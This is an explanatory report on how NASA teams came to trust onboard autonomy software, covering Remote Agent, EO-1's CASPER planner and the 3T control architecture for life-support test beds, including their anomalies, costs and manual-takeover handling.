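The disable command, which Nayak and colleagues considered important in winning the project over, reduced the harm a failure could do, as did the limits on Remote Agent's use of the engine and the camera. The project's decisions are good evidence that it expected to get a healthy probe back, but much weaker evidence that it trusted the Planner to make good decisions, although the people who built the software interpreted them that way.

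The same developers report that onboard planning had been the hardest part for operators to accept since the project began. When Garret told Bell about his earlier work on Mars rovers, he suggested that people who operate spacecraft for a living are unlikely to welcome software meant to replace them. That may have contributed, but the operators also had a good technical reason for their reluctance, since even the developers could not say exactly when Remote Agent was guaranteed to act correctly.

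The developers felt some of this discomfort themselves when the Planner's search in flight did not match the rehearsal. They later called their reaction a "surprising mirror of the autonomy critics' objections." They concluded that operators should stop expecting complete predictability. The Planner had never been given that combination of pictures, they argued, but they had tested how it handled each one, and those tests could justify confidence in how it handled the combination.

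One of the late problems that testers found in the Planner occurred only when three quantities varied together, so it was sensible for an operator to want to read the whole plan before the probe carried it out. The 12-hour run, whose plan was made on the ground, would have allowed that.

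## How did operators of later spacecraft come to trust onboard autonomy?

Remote Agent met its test objectives, but NASA did not then give its other probes similar software. In the abstract of his 2012 talk, Garret calls the experiment "a resounding technological success, but a political disaster" and says it is the reason NASA had not flown an autonomous mission since.

In *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, Freed, Bonasso and colleagues thought managers had understandable reasons to refuse autonomy software. They came from Ames, Johnson and JPL, and one of them, Barney Pell, had worked on Remote Agent. The software's decisions were hard to inspect and so hard to evaluate. Some of it was research code, whose features depended partly on what would make a publishable paper. The rest was custom-built, so its first mission was also its first real use. Aircraft makers, unlike planners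 of deep-space missions, can test new automation in flight for months, with a pilot who can take over or land early if it misbehaves.

The order of events favours this explanation. In 1997, two years before Remote Agent flew, the Deep Space 1 project cut its role from the whole mission to a few days, so managers were already reluctant. Garret could still be right that the experiment failed to change their minds or made them more reluctant. Freed and colleagues can't settle this, because they acknowledge that nobody had comprehensively studied why missions refused the technology. They base their analysis on the experience of people who had tried to get it on board.

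### Small steps and what they cost

Freed and colleagues propose several remedies, including better verification. In a controlled experiment on the software of K9, a NASA test rover, model checking and two other analysis methods outperformed traditional testing, especially at finding concurrency errors like the one that stalled Remote Agent. Freed and colleagues also propose letting the engineers who know the hardware write the models, which AI researchers had written for Remote Agent.

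They also want managers to extend the software's authority gradually. A mission might begin with an ordinary command sequence and let the software adjust only the timing. Later it could let the software reorder actions, then choose between methods of reaching a goal, and then decide which goals to pursue or abandon. The software becomes less predictable at each step, but operators have had time to watch it at the step before. They would use this adjustable autonomy (Freed and colleagues call it "variable") to build trust over months, as well as to take over when something breaks.

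Freed's *Trusted Autonomy for Space Flight Systems* notes in a footnote that the small steps that build trust may not bring steady savings. A draft of the paper goes further and warns that partial automation can cost more than the original arrangement. If the software is allowed to reorder a sequence but people still have to write and check it, the mission pays for both the software and the manual work. A manager could reasonably decline the first step because the savings come only several steps later.

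Freed and colleagues consider a long record of use, preferably by many different users, perhaps the most effective source of trust. Their own example is a water-recycling system in Houston, which engineers let run unattended overnight only after three months. But spacecraft software can't build up such a record unless a mission team first agrees to fly it.

### A satellite with its main job done

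Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) was a good candidate for testing onboard autonomy. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland operated the satellite, which launched in November 2000 to test new imaging instruments. By January 2002 it had met all its original goals. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) reports more than 5,000 successful observations against a target of 1,000. The satellite had cost over $100 million and still had paying customers, but a failure would no longer have ruined the mission.

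It also had room for the software on a second processor, which managed the data recorder and was identical to the one that commanded the spacecraft. JPL put its Autonomous Sciencecraft software there so that a crash would not directly stop the main computer. The software could use about 4 million instructions per second, while a desktop computer of the time could run 2,000 to 3,000 million.

To monitor Mount Etna, for example, the software worked as follows:

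1. The ground sends up a list of targets, including the volcano.
2. CASPER, the onboard planning program, schedules an image of it.
3. SCL, a program that carries out plans, breaks the activity into commands and passes them to the flight software.
4. Image-analysis software counts the unusually hot pixels and compares the number with an earlier image.
5. If there is new activity, the satellite keeps the image and CASPER schedules another. If there isn't, the satellite can discard the image.

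Unlike Remote Agent's Planner, CASPER started with a plan that already contained conflicts and repaired them one at a time. If two observations together needed more power than the satellite had, CASPER could move or delete one, then look for the next conflict. It planned in detail only about six hours ahead because a full week's plan, with some 7,800 activities, would have taken 224 megabytes of memory, and CASPER had 32.

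People still did a lot of the work. They calculated when the satellite would pass over each target and managed the spin of its reaction wheels, which control where it points. They also had to send up the possible follow-up image before the software analysed the first one, so the software was choosing between follow-ups that people had prepared. The science team would have liked to tell the satellite to keep photographing a flood until it receded, but the predicted time of a pass two weeks away could be off by a couple of seconds, a serious error for an image that took eight seconds.

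### Fourteen months of tests

The EO-1 team had time for intermediate steps, whereas the Deep Space 1 project had skipped its planned 12-hour run and gone straight to onboard planning. Chien and colleagues report that EO-1 detected clouds on board in March 2003 and in July executed commands that CASPER had generated on the ground. In October the software took a calibration image and sent it to the ground, both without human help. It began taking science images in January 2004, and in March it first selected a follow-up target from its own analysis.

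For the early tests, the operators uploaded the code a few days beforehand. Afterwards, they reset the recorder's processor, which restarted with its original flight software. The new software therefore had no authority after a test unless somebody loaded it again.

The team was also careful with decisions it could not reverse. In the cloud test, the software was supposed to delete images that were too cloudy. The engineers replaced the deletion with a dummy activity, so the satellite recorded the decision but still sent the image down. They could then look at the image and judge whether deleting it would have been right. This way of testing a system's decisions takes little effort and works wherever the system can record what it would have done.

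JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* lists four tasks that the software had to demonstrate five times each: taking an image, sending data to Earth, discarding uninteresting data and choosing a new target. The software completed the 20 demonstrations in May 2004 and a 100-hour run that September. JPL says the software became EO-1's primary operations system in November 2004 and ran around the clock from January 2005. By August 2005, it had taken about 2,700 more images.

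This contradicts the broad version of Garret's claim. When he gave his talk, NASA had been flying an autonomous satellite for years. Remote Agent had helped, because the EO-1 team borrowed its testers' method of choosing tests to cover pairs of parameter values. With 38 parameters, the team expected that part of the testing to need fewer than 100 cases. The funding came from the New Millennium Program, which had also sponsored Deep Space 1, so the earlier experiment had not discouraged everyone at NASA.

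Garret's narrower claim, that no *interplanetary* spacecraft had since been under fully autonomous control, still holds because EO-1 never left Earth orbit. JPL worked on adapting the software's image analysis for Mars Odyssey, a probe orbiting Mars, but Odyssey's computer was too limited for the planning and execution programs. That obstacle had nothing to do with politics. However, JPL wrote in its report that no future project manager would consider the software unless it had proved itself in flight. JPL's developers evidently didn't expect Remote Agent's flight five years earlier to do much to convince managers.

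### Several layers of checks

The developers repeated important safety checks at several levels. Chien and colleagues give two examples:

| Level | An instrument overheats from being on too long | The Sun shines into an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Operations team | Check that an "off" command follows each "on" command soon enough | Check where the satellite points whenever the covers are open |
| CASPER | Schedule "on" and "off" within the time limit | Schedule turns only when the covers are closed |
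| SCL | Turn the instrument off if it has been on too long | Block a turn while the covers are open |
| Flight software | Shut the instrument down | Enter safe mode if the covers are open and pointing near the Sun |

JPL's report calls this protection "triple redundant", which overstates how independent the levels were. The developers automatically generated SCL's checks on the satellite's state and resources from CASPER's model. This prevented accidental inconsistencies between the two programs, but a mistake in the model could pass into both. The flight software's separate fault protection was therefore the better safeguard against a wrong model.

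SCL was meant to confirm the satellite's state before and after each command, but the data sometimes arrived too slowly. The team also had to omit these checks completely for several time-critical commands, so SCL issued those commands much as an ordinary sequence would.

Operators could at least use CASPER's telemetry to reconstruct what it had done. The developers used 224 of the 248 bytes available in its telemetry packet to report the program's health, each change CASPER made to the plan, and any spacecraft reading that differed from its prediction. Engineers could replay this data on a test computer to reproduce the decisions made in orbit. The packet showed which conflict CASPER had chosen to repair but not the alternatives, which were in longer log files that took operators extra work to retrieve. Freed and colleagues had complained that such software was hard to inspect. The telemetry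 made CASPER easier to inspect, but it explained decisions only after CASPER had made them.

### What went wrong

The software had about 25 anomalies in its first 22 months, and the mission lost images because of four of them. Anomalies became more frequent after new releases. The most common cause was an error in the model of the spacecraft.

Many of these errors got through because the ground test beds lacked some of the satellite's hardware. One rule required the radio transceiver to have the right voltage and current before it could be switched on. On the ground, a simulator always supplied the "on" values, so the rule seemed to work. In orbit, the readings were valid only once the transceiver was on. In July 2004, SCL blocked a scheduled downlink for this reason, and the operators had to start it themselves. Because the downlink had failed, another rule made SCL block the next command,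 which would have erased the images from the recorder.

In January 2005, operators made an unscheduled contact with the satellite and switched the transceiver on by hand. CASPER had planned to switch it on for the next contact, but its model did not allow turning on something that was already on, so it deleted the planned contact. The operators soon switched the transceiver off again, but by then it was too close to the scheduled time for CASPER to restore the contact. The team fixed this by removing the rule, so that people could make unplanned contacts without disturbing the rest of the schedule.

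Freed and colleagues warn more generally that software that resumes after a person has intervened may have incorrect information about the equipment. On EO-1, the information was accurate when CASPER received it, but CASPER erred by acting at once on a condition that would last only a few minutes. JPL's engineers considered having CASPER delay such repairs until they were necessary, but that work was still experimental.

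The most damaging anomaly JPL describes came three weeks later. CASPER tried to separate two overlapping observations but left the satellite in an abnormal state that conflicted with every later image, and it began deleting them all. The operators noticed only when expected images failed to arrive, and the mission had lost 11 images by the time they stopped the software. The team sent up a patch, but in June another overlap left the instrument covers open and CASPER again began deleting images. This time SCL detected the open covers before a turn and closed them, which returned the satellite to a normal state.

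Operators caused some of the anomalies. One operator loaded a daily list of goals to one memory address but copied from another, so CASPER received random data. It rejected the data and went back to its existing plan. In May 2005 a new ground procedure deleted the list while CASPER was reading it, and CASPER stopped running. The operators discovered this after the satellite missed two contacts.

None of these failures destroyed the satellite, and most did little harm. The 11 images were about 0.4% of the roughly 3,000 that the software had taken by then or soon afterwards. EO-1 had several ten-minute contacts with Earth a day, so somebody usually found out about a fault within hours. Many of the same faults would have been far more serious in a spacecraft that had contact with Earth once a week.

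### What the operators gained

Before the software, people normally chose EO-1's targets 7 to 14 days ahead and then built the commands by hand. The software let the satellite respond to an eruption or flood within several hours. When hardware problems disabled two ground stations that normally handled over half of the satellite's contacts, related planning software on the ground helped the team produce new schedules within hours.

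EO-1's annual operating cost fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million. *Autonomous Software Improves Data Flow*, a Space.com article, attributes the whole reduction to the software. JPL attributes only about half of it to the software, or $1 million a year, based on an estimate by the mission's manager. That is still a large saving for a satellite that would otherwise have cost around $2.6 million a year. Chien told Space.com that the lower costs had probably led NASA to extend the mission to October 2007. The satellite operated until March 2017, according to eoPortal's *EO-1 (Earth Observing-1)*.

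JPL's larger claims are less convincing. It says the software increased the science return for each downlink more than a hundredfold. The calculation compares 97,350 megabytes of images with the 837 megabytes that the software selected to send down:

97,350 / 837 ≈ 116.

This measures how much data the satellite could leave out. It equals a gain in science only if the discarded data had no value, and a scientist with a new question might have wanted it. JPL values the benefit at $21.6 million a year by multiplying a tenfold increase in science by the price of images customers were already buying, but nobody was paying ten times as much. The $1 million the mission saved is much better evidence of what the software was worth to the mission's operators.

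### A diagnosis without a repair

In September 2004 the team added Livingstone 2, a successor to Remote Agent's diagnostic program. *Livingstone Model-Based Diagnosis of Earth Observing One*, by Hayden, Sweet and Christa, describes a model of two imaging instruments and the data recorder. In one test, the readings suggested that an instrument's cover had not opened. Livingstone 2 kept two explanations: the cover was stuck, or both sensors reporting its position had failed. It ranked the stuck cover, a single failure, as more likely, but kept the other explanation in case new readings ruled out the first.

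Livingstone 2 had less authority than its predecessor. On Deep Space 1, Livingstone proposed repairs and the Executive carried them out. On EO-1, Livingstone 2 gave its diagnosis to ground controllers (Satellite Today, *NASA Sends Artificial Intelligence To Test Satellite*, 2004), who decided what to do. *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment* (Hayden, Sweet and Shulman, 2005) still described passing a diagnosis to the onboard planner, so that it could work around a broken part, as a "long-term vision".

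They call its performance in orbit "flawless", but the faults in the demonstrations were simulated, and much of the rest of its work was to track a healthy satellite without raising false alarms. That ability is useful to confirm before giving a program more authority, since operators soon ignore one that keeps reporting faults that don't exist. The demonstrations provide little evidence of how well the program would diagnose a real failure that its model did not include.

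### Faster decisions in orbit

EO-1's software still took about an hour to analyse an image and respond, according to Tech Briefs, and by then the satellite had travelled more than halfway around the Earth. Newer systems are designed to decide during the same pass. NASA has tested Dynamic Targeting, a JPL technology meant to let a satellite choose within seconds where to point, so that it can avoid clouds or image an eruption. Nobody on the ground has time to approve such a decision, so people can only set the criteria beforehand and check the results afterwards.

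Even so, EO-1's long record did not make onboard autonomy routine. SpaceNews describes mission planners as still risk-averse and wary of untested algorithms. Goddard has responded with OnAIR, an open-source platform that makes such software easier to try out. A prototype is flying on drones first, which gives developers some of the record of use that Freed and colleagues wanted without risking a spacecraft.

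### Who plans for the Mars rovers

NASA took a more cautious route with Spirit and Opportunity, the two rovers that landed on Mars in January 2004. Their daily planning program, MAPGEN, used technology descended from Remote Agent's Planner but ran on Earth. It could propose a schedule and keep activities consistent with the flight rules. Much of what made one plan better than another was hard to write down as rules, so a person then moved or removed activities and decided when the plan was good enough. The team turned the finished plan into command sequences and checked them before sending them up, so MAPGEN could be useful well before anyone trusted it to command a rover.

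Perseverance, which landed in 2021, makes more of its decisions on board. Its navigation software uses camera images to find a safe path around obstacles to a destination that people have chosen. The rover also has an onboard planner that can reschedule the day's activities if one finishes early or uses less energy than expected. The ground team still supplies the activities and their priorities, so the planner can change when activities happen but cannot add new investigations.

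In December 2025 JPL tried automating a different part of the work, the choice of waypoints, which human route planners normally make. For two Perseverance drives, a generative AI model chose them using images taken from orbit. The model ran on Earth and had no direct control of the rover. Engineers reviewed the routes and tested the commands in a detailed simulation of Perseverance before sending them to Mars. Orbital images miss small hazards that the rover's own cameras can pick up, so the rover still relied on its navigation software to get safely from one waypoint to the next.

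## How did the 3T architecture run life-support test beds?

3T is a control architecture with a planner, a sequencer and a layer of low-level control skills. It ran the water-recycling system that Freed and colleagues gave as an example of trust built through use. Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center had designed 3T for robots that ran for a few hours at most. Between 1995 and 2002 they used it on a series of life-support test beds, the last of which ran for more than a year. 3T's planner and sequencer did much the same jobs as Remote Agent's Planner and Executive, but 3T handled faults with hand-written procedures and had no diagnostic model like Livingstone's.

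### Storing oxygen to burn waste

In a 1997 test, an incinerator burned the crew's solid waste every four days. It used oxygen much faster than people do, so 3T had to store oxygen from a chamber of growing wheat before each burn. 3T also had to keep the oxygen level in the crew's chamber safe, since too much is a fire hazard and too little harms people. Kortenkamp, Schreckenghost and Bonasso sort the decisions about oxygen into strategy, tactics and hardware control in *Three NASA Application Domains for Integrated Planning, Scheduling and Execution*. These categories roughly match 3T's three tiers.

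The planner worked on a timescale of hours or days. It scheduled the incinerator's burns and the planting and harvesting of wheat, and changed the gas targets for the airlock that supplied the incinerator with air. It listed tasks in time order and passed each one to the sequencer when it was due.

The sequencer used a library of procedures to break a task, such as filling an oxygen tank, into steps. A procedure could contain several methods, each with conditions for its use, and the sequencer picked the one that fitted the current state of the equipment.

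Skills were small programs that worked directly with the hardware. One might open a valve, while another held a gas at its target level by repeatedly reading a sensor and adjusting the flow. Others only monitored the data and alerted the sequencer to anything significant. Dowell and Chen explain in *Requirements for Planners for High-level Monitoring and Control of Advanced Life Support* that this kept most readings from reaching the sequencer. The plant chamber alone had more than 200 data channels.

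In *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System*, Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery print the code that the bottom two tiers of a later test bed used to turn a valve. The sequencer first checks whether the valve is already in the right position, and skips the step if it is. Otherwise it activates one skill to turn the valve and another to wait for the position sensors to confirm the move. If the confirmation doesn't arrive within a time limit, the step fails. At most one of the valve's three sensor lines should be on, and the skill reports "unknown" if more than one is on.

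A tier that can't complete its task notifies the tier above, a principle that Bonasso and colleagues call "cognizant failure". For example, if the valve that fills the oxygen tank sticks, the skill tier reports that the valve has not reached its position. The sequencer tries another method, such as filling a different tank, and if no method works, it puts the equipment in a safe state. The planner can then make a new plan, perhaps one that postpones the next burn.

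The skills could confirm within seconds that a valve had moved, but according to Dowell and Chen, some actions took more than an hour to appreciably change the oxygen level in the crew's chamber. The significance of a reading could also depend on the schedule. High carbon dioxide was normal during or just after a burn but alarming at other times, so Dowell and Chen wanted the planner to supply that context.

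### One man and a wheat crop

The first test bed, in August 1995, used wheat to supply one man's oxygen. *Control of Air Revitalization Using Plants* (Edeen, Dominick and colleagues, 1996) reports that staff planted the crop in a sealed growth chamber on 24 July. The man entered the adjoining airlock on day 17 of the wheat's growth and stayed for 15 days, 1 hour and 20 minutes, while a ventilation system mixed the air between the chamber and the airlock. The plan in *Early Human Testing of Advanced Life Support Systems, Phase I* (1995) called for about 11 square metres of growing area, with physical and chemical equipment as a complement and backup.

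The engineers tried three ways of matching the plants' output to the man's needs, and all three worked. They first used the physical and chemical equipment to make up the difference, then changed the brightness of the lamps to speed up or slow photosynthesis, and finally limited the carbon dioxide available to the plants.

Here 3T only monitored the wheat's climate and nutrients and issued warnings. The equipment ran on conventional process-control software, which Schreckenghost, Ryan and colleagues (1998), in *Intelligent Control of Life Support Systems for Space Habitats*, describe as manually intensive. Bonasso and colleagues don't specify which tiers they used, but monitoring and warnings alone would not have needed a planner.

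### Four people for 91 days

3T first took control of equipment in the third phase of NASA's Lunar-Mars Life Support Test Project. For that test, two men and two women lived in a sealed chamber for 91 days in autumn 1997. Machines recycled the air for three of them, and wheat in a separate chamber did so for the fourth. The wheat removed, on average, as much carbon dioxide each day as 1.1 people produce, according to *Performance of Wheat for Air Revitalization and Food Production* (1998). Staff planted it in stages 16 to 24 days apart to keep the oxygen supply steadier.

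All three tiers were in use. 3T moved oxygen and carbon dioxide among the two chambers, the airlock and several pressurised tanks. It also chose the best available source of carbon dioxide for the plants and reconfigured the equipment for each burn, planting and harvest. Kortenkamp and colleagues considered the planner essential for these changes, but they wanted its schedules to give more exact start and stop times.

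The software ran from 6 October to 19 December, or about four-fifths of the 91 days. The two daily console shifts of earlier tests had come to 112 hours a week. With 3T, Schreckenghost and colleagues report, routine operation took six to eight hours a week, each burn took another six and each planting and harvest another three. With a burn every four days, the extra time for burns averages

7/4 × 6 = 10.5 hours a week.

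The total is then 16.5 to 18.5 hours a week before any planting or harvesting. This is still a reduction of more than 80%, but the burns took more of the engineers' time than everything else 3T did in an ordinary week. The incinerator's own software was shut down between burns, so somebody had to start it and reconnect its data each time.

People also calibrated sensors, adjusted the control strategies and copied data logs to a central computer three times a week. When nutrients leached away and some of the wheat died, staff planted extra crops and corrected the nutrient balance by hand. Kortenkamp and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on habitat control that the software failed in situations nobody had coded for, and that programmers and life-support experts then had to add the missing information at considerable expense.

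The test provides better evidence about workload than about trust. Staff were on site around the clock because other life-support equipment needed them. Bonasso and colleagues concede that the test team therefore never had to give 3T complete control.

### Four machines for cleaning water

The team next used 3T's bottom two tiers to run a biological water processor for 450 days. Biswas, Bonasso and colleagues (2005) date this test to 1998–1999 in *Requirements for an Autonomous Control Architecture for Advanced Life Support Systems*, but Bonasso and colleagues say it began in summer 1999. An improved processor then became the first stage of the integrated water recovery system. Volunteers supplied the waste water by donating urine, showering and washing their hands at the laboratory.

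The table lists the stages in order. The last column gives the target carbon level in the water after each stage. The waste water starts with 600 milligrams of carbon per litre.

| Subsystem | How it cleans the water | 3T's main task | Carbon (mg per litre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological processor | Microbes break down organic compounds and ammonia | Adjust the feed pump to keep a separator tank about half full | 20 |
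| Reverse osmosis | Pressure forces water through membranes and leaves brine behind | Set pumps and valves for each phase of a cycle lasting about 4.5 hours | 3 |
| Air evaporation | Hot air evaporates water from a wick soaked in the brine | Start when enough brine has collected and stop when it runs out | 3 |
| Post-processing | Resin beds and ultraviolet lamps remove the last traces | Turn on the lamps when water arrives and send back water that isn't clean enough | Below 0.5 |

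Typical tap water has about 1.5. Reverse osmosis supplied about 85% of the clean water, and evaporation recovered the other 15% from the brine.

3T handled more than 200 sensors and actuators. In earlier tests the control team had worked with existing equipment, but here it helped choose the hardware, though it did not always get what it wanted. Bonasso and colleagues recount that the manager chose pumps that did not report their speed, because the alternatives were too expensive or unsuitable. 3T would have to use the pressure in the tubes to determine whether a pump had responded to a command, which would take three to five minutes.

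The first two subsystems started in April 2000 and the others in December. The microbes needed one or two months to establish themselves, so starting in two stages gave the team time to finish building the rest. The full system ran from January 2001 to mid-April 2002, and the team says 3T operated autonomously for those sixteen months.

### Control without much planning

Each subsystem reacted mainly to the water it received, so the whole system could come to a stop without anyone having planned the sequence. For example, if high pressure shut down reverse osmosis, the evaporator kept supplying the post-processor until its tank of clean water was empty. The post-processor then went into standby because no water was arriving, and the evaporator did the same because it had no brine. Upstream, the separator tank began to fill, so 3T slowed the biological processor's feed pump until it stopped.

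This design largely removed the need for 3T's planner. Engineers provided most of the top-level direction, while the sequencer and skills did nearly all the automated work. But the procedures became more complicated. The procedure for managing the evaporator's tank needed two methods when the evaporator ran alone. Programmers had to rewrite both and add five more to connect the evaporator to the other subsystems.

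The top tier came into use about halfway through the test, when the biological processor began to clog. Water flowed through eight coiled tubes lined with a film of bacteria, which could thicken enough to block a tube. A blockage sent more water through the other tubes, which could tear healthy film from their walls. Staff cleared a tube by turning its airflow up to maximum for several minutes, and eventually they had to come in on nights and weekends to do it.

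The processor's engineer asked whether 3T's top tier could take over clearing the tubes. The control team wrote a scheduler that every hour compared each tube's pressure with its limit. It ranked the tubes by the difference and by the time since their last clearing, then had the sequencer clear one. By the end it was clearing a tube every hour around the clock, so each tube's turn came about every eight hours. A few tubes still needed manual help.

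Bonasso and colleagues call this their "best AI win" and say the processor would not have survived the second half of the test without it. They also take the request as proof that the test needed AI. That conclusion is too strong, because the program ranked eight tubes and, by their own description, solved a simple scheduling problem. The 1997 test is better evidence for the planner, because it had to coordinate crops, burns and gas supplies over several weeks.

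### 84 hours of downtime

Bonasso and colleagues report that the software ran unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 hours, or 98.75% of the test period. But 6,768 hours is only 282 days, so the figure can't cover all sixteen months. It would fit the main test, which the team restarted in March 2001 and finished on 25 December. They restarted it with resin beds cut to a third of their size because the beds had lasted much longer than expected. The 84 hours of downtime average about nine a month over that period, but Bonasso and colleagues give about six.

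The percentage measures how long the software kept running, not how rarely people had to help. Most of the problems began outside the software:

| Source | Problems |
|---|---|
| Water equipment | Hardware failures halted the system about 25 times; the main reverse-osmosis pump wore out, as did a blower |
| Sensors | Readings drifted; pressure sensors and flow meters slowly degraded |
| Control computers | A power supply failed; staff eventually replaced almost every computer |
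| Network | A faulty data packet arrived roughly every six weeks |
| Building | The power failed five or six times |
| Microbes | Growth clogged the tubes |
| Control software | All the team's programs leaked memory; the sequencer stopped on faulty data; skills left pumps running when they lost contact with it |

A memory leak occurs when a program keeps taking small amounts of memory without releasing them. Ordinary debugging did not reveal these leaks because they took weeks to cause problems.

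Ageing equipment could also appear to fail suddenly. The oxygen concentrator in the post-processor took a minute and a half to reach full speed, and devices like this took several seconds longer as they aged. The sequencer's time limit then ran out even though the device still worked. For about the first six months, the engineers often struggled to tell whether such a problem came from the hardware or the software.

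### When the sequencer disappeared

The faulty packets, which Bonasso and colleagues class as a network problem, only triggered the failure. A bad packet stopped the sequencer from reading its messages, which piled up in the program that relayed them. After about an hour that program crashed, causing the skill tier to crash as well. The pumps and valves stayed at their last settings.

This always happened at night, after the engineers' last check at about 11 p.m. Once, a pump emptied its tank and pushed air into the resin beds, which staff had to repack by hand. Another time, the reverse-osmosis unit sucked the separator tank dry and drew air into its membranes, ruining the membranes.

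Both accidents exposed a gap in "cognizant failure". Each tier reported problems to the tier above, but the skills had no instructions for losing the sequencer. Soon after the March restart, the team therefore added a watchdog timer to each subsystem's skills. If the skills received nothing from the sequencer for five minutes, they put their subsystem into a protected state, for example by turning off the evaporator's heaters and pump. Much like a spacecraft's fault protection, this worked without the software that normally issued commands. The timers protected the equipment from network failures for the rest of the test.

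A power failure stopped the pumps but left the valves where they were. To speed recovery, the sequencer recorded the state of the whole system every 30 seconds. If reverse osmosis stopped 20 minutes into a phase, for example, the sequencer would read the record on restarting, check the valves and pumps, set the phase timer to 20 minutes and carry on. This worked because its procedures already skipped any step whose result was in place. However, a person had to restart the software, and for security reasons could do so only from the laboratory.

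### A power supply and the team's trust

The failing power supply damaged the water team's confidence the most. In spring 2000 it began to reset the processors that controlled the biological unit, and each reset set the pump speeds to zero. The microbes could survive only five or six hours without fresh water. The first reset came after the last evening check, so staff found the colonies dead in the morning and needed two weeks to grow new ones. The team then assigned people to watch the controls around the clock.

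More resets followed over a weekend, and the team disconnected both subsystems from 3T and ran them by hand. After the control engineers replaced the power supply, the water team still waited two weeks before reconnecting 3T. The team then kept up the round-the-clock shifts for another two weeks, until 3T caught a real fault, a failed pump.

The software caused none of this, but the water team was right to count it against the control system, because the microbes died whether the fault was in the program or in the rack it ran on. The team judged another control failure far more likely than a failure of the water equipment. Bonasso and colleagues concluded that automation "must last longer than the hardware" it controls.

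The same caution returned when all four subsystems started in January 2001. At first the manager required somebody to be present overnight and at weekends, and allowed fully autonomous operation only at the end of the month. (Freed and colleagues put the wait at three months.)

### Repairs from down the hall

Hardware failures stopped the system about 25 times in roughly a year, or about once every two weeks. Staff could replace a pump or a computer from outside, and they changed the evaporator's wick about every 45 days. A crew on the way to Mars would have to make all these repairs itself with the parts on board.

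Programmers added procedures while the system ran, usually after discussing them with the water team at a weekly meeting. For example, the post-processor's skills had calculated average water quality from the volume in the product tank, which stopped changing whenever 3T sent dirty water back for another pass. As the membranes aged, this happened more often and the calculation became less accurate. The programmers had the sequencer do the calculation during those periods, because the sequencer could read the flow rates from the other subsystems.

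Other changes took time to work out. The reverse-osmosis membranes needed regular flushing, at first every 36 hours. It took more than a week and a half of experiments to find that flushing every 18 hours worked better, and the best interval could change again within a month.

The test exposed 3T to real waste water, living microbes and machinery that wore out, and it ran long enough to reveal memory leaks and drifting sensors. It is good evidence that software can handle routine control for months if engineers keep repairing and revising the system, but much weaker evidence that a crew could rely on 3T alone, because nobody's survival depended on the water and the staff could accept losing a colony of microbes.

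Johnson Space Center planned more ambitious tests in BIO-Plex, a complex of five connected chambers. Kortenkamp and colleagues described crewed tests there of up to 425 days, with no ground staff monitoring the facility, and expected the first test in 2003. In 2005, Biswas and colleagues were working with a computer simulation of a lunar habitat.

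## How do people take over part of a life-support system and hand it back?

In spring 2000, the water team lost confidence in 3T, disconnected two whole subsystems, and ran them by hand. 3T's designers had wanted people to be able to take over much smaller parts, such as a single pump, while the software kept running everything else.

Dorais and colleagues describe how an engineer in the 91-day test of 1997 could already switch off the automatic transfer of either oxygen or carbon dioxide, rearrange the gas flow by hand and then switch the automation back on. The engineer's commands still went through 3T, which left them in place until manual control ended.

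### What the software needed

In the 1997 test, people could stand in for any of 3T's tiers. An engineer could choose the strategy instead of the planner, or order the steps instead of the sequencer. This helped the team install the system from the bottom up, because engineers could do the work of a tier that wasn't ready yet. They could also try new ways of moving gas during the test.

Schreckenghost's *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy* lists when people had to intervene. They did so when events were uncontrollable, the operation was of a new kind, an instrument was unavailable, safety required a person, or the engineers preferred their own tactics. When a measurement could come only from the laboratory, 3T requested the result from the engineers.

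3T needed more than a switch between manual and automatic control. Its monitoring ran separately from its control, so engineers still received warnings during manual control. Interlocks could suspend all control for safety. When engineers took a sensor out of use to calibrate it, 3T adapted its control to work without it. The planner or a person could change control targets and alarm limits while the system ran.

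Dorais and colleagues add that the software has to detect the effects of what people do, which may require extra sensors. They also suggest comparing the equipment with a simulation. If turning on a heater warms the simulated chamber but not the real one, the heater or its temperature sensor may be faulty.

Engineers used these features in a test with four people in the chamber. But neither paper reports how many takeovers there were or how often 3T had trouble resuming, so the test is weak evidence about how safe the handovers were.

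### A pump comes back running

An invented example, based on the Houston water system, shows what can go wrong. The feed pump sends waste water into the biological processor. 3T adjusts the pump's speed to keep a separator tank half full, and the reverse-osmosis unit draws water from that tank. An engineer needs two hours to replace a worn part in the pump.

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, so that it now contains *V* = 5 litres, and the reverse-osmosis unit draws *q* = 0.1 litres a minute. Without the pump, the tank will be empty after

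*t* = *V* / *q* = 5 / 0.1 = 50 minutes.

The job will take longer than that, and the real system once ruined its membranes by drawing the tank dry, so the software also has to stop the reverse-osmosis unit. The evaporator and the post-processor can keep running automatically until they run out of water.

| Stage | Information the software needs | Actions to block |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer asks for the pump | Which pump it is, who is taking it and which running procedures use it | Automatic commands to that pump |
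| The pump stops | Evidence that it has really stopped | The start of the repair, until that evidence arrives |
| The engineer works | The tank's level, and which sensors the work has disturbed | Restarting the pump or the reverse-osmosis unit |
| The engineer hands the pump back | The present state of the pump, valves and tank | Automatic commands based on readings from before the repair |

Even the second stage can be slow, because 3T had to wait several minutes before it could confirm a pump command from the tube pressures. A software block would also not reliably protect the engineer's hands, because a fault in the control computer might restart the pump, so the engineer would want to cut the pump's power too.

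When a tank is low, 3T normally speeds up the feed pump. That would be dangerous during the repair, while someone has the pump open.

After the repair, the engineer tests the pump at 0.25 litres a minute and hands it back without turning it off. The software's record still lists it as stopped. 3T's procedures skip any step whose result is already in place, so software that trusted this record would not send a "stop" command. With the reverse-osmosis unit off, the tank's 5 litres of free space would fill in

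5 / 0.25 = 20 minutes.

A high-level sensor should trigger a warning before then. But the automatic response would be to slow the pump, and the software could skip that step too, because the record lists the pump's speed as zero. The published 3T code for turning a valve avoids this mistake by reading the valve's position sensors before it skips the step, but the software can't make the same quick check on a pump that doesn't report its speed.

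Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues dealt with the same problem in *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, where a robot arm running on 3T shared a maintenance job with a person. They warn that the person may forget to secure a fastener, or may put a tool back at a slightly different angle, which can make it "difficult and dangerous" for the robot to resume. At first they had cameras periodically scan the whole work area, which took time. They then had the robot look for an object again only if its recorded position was old or an operation had failed.

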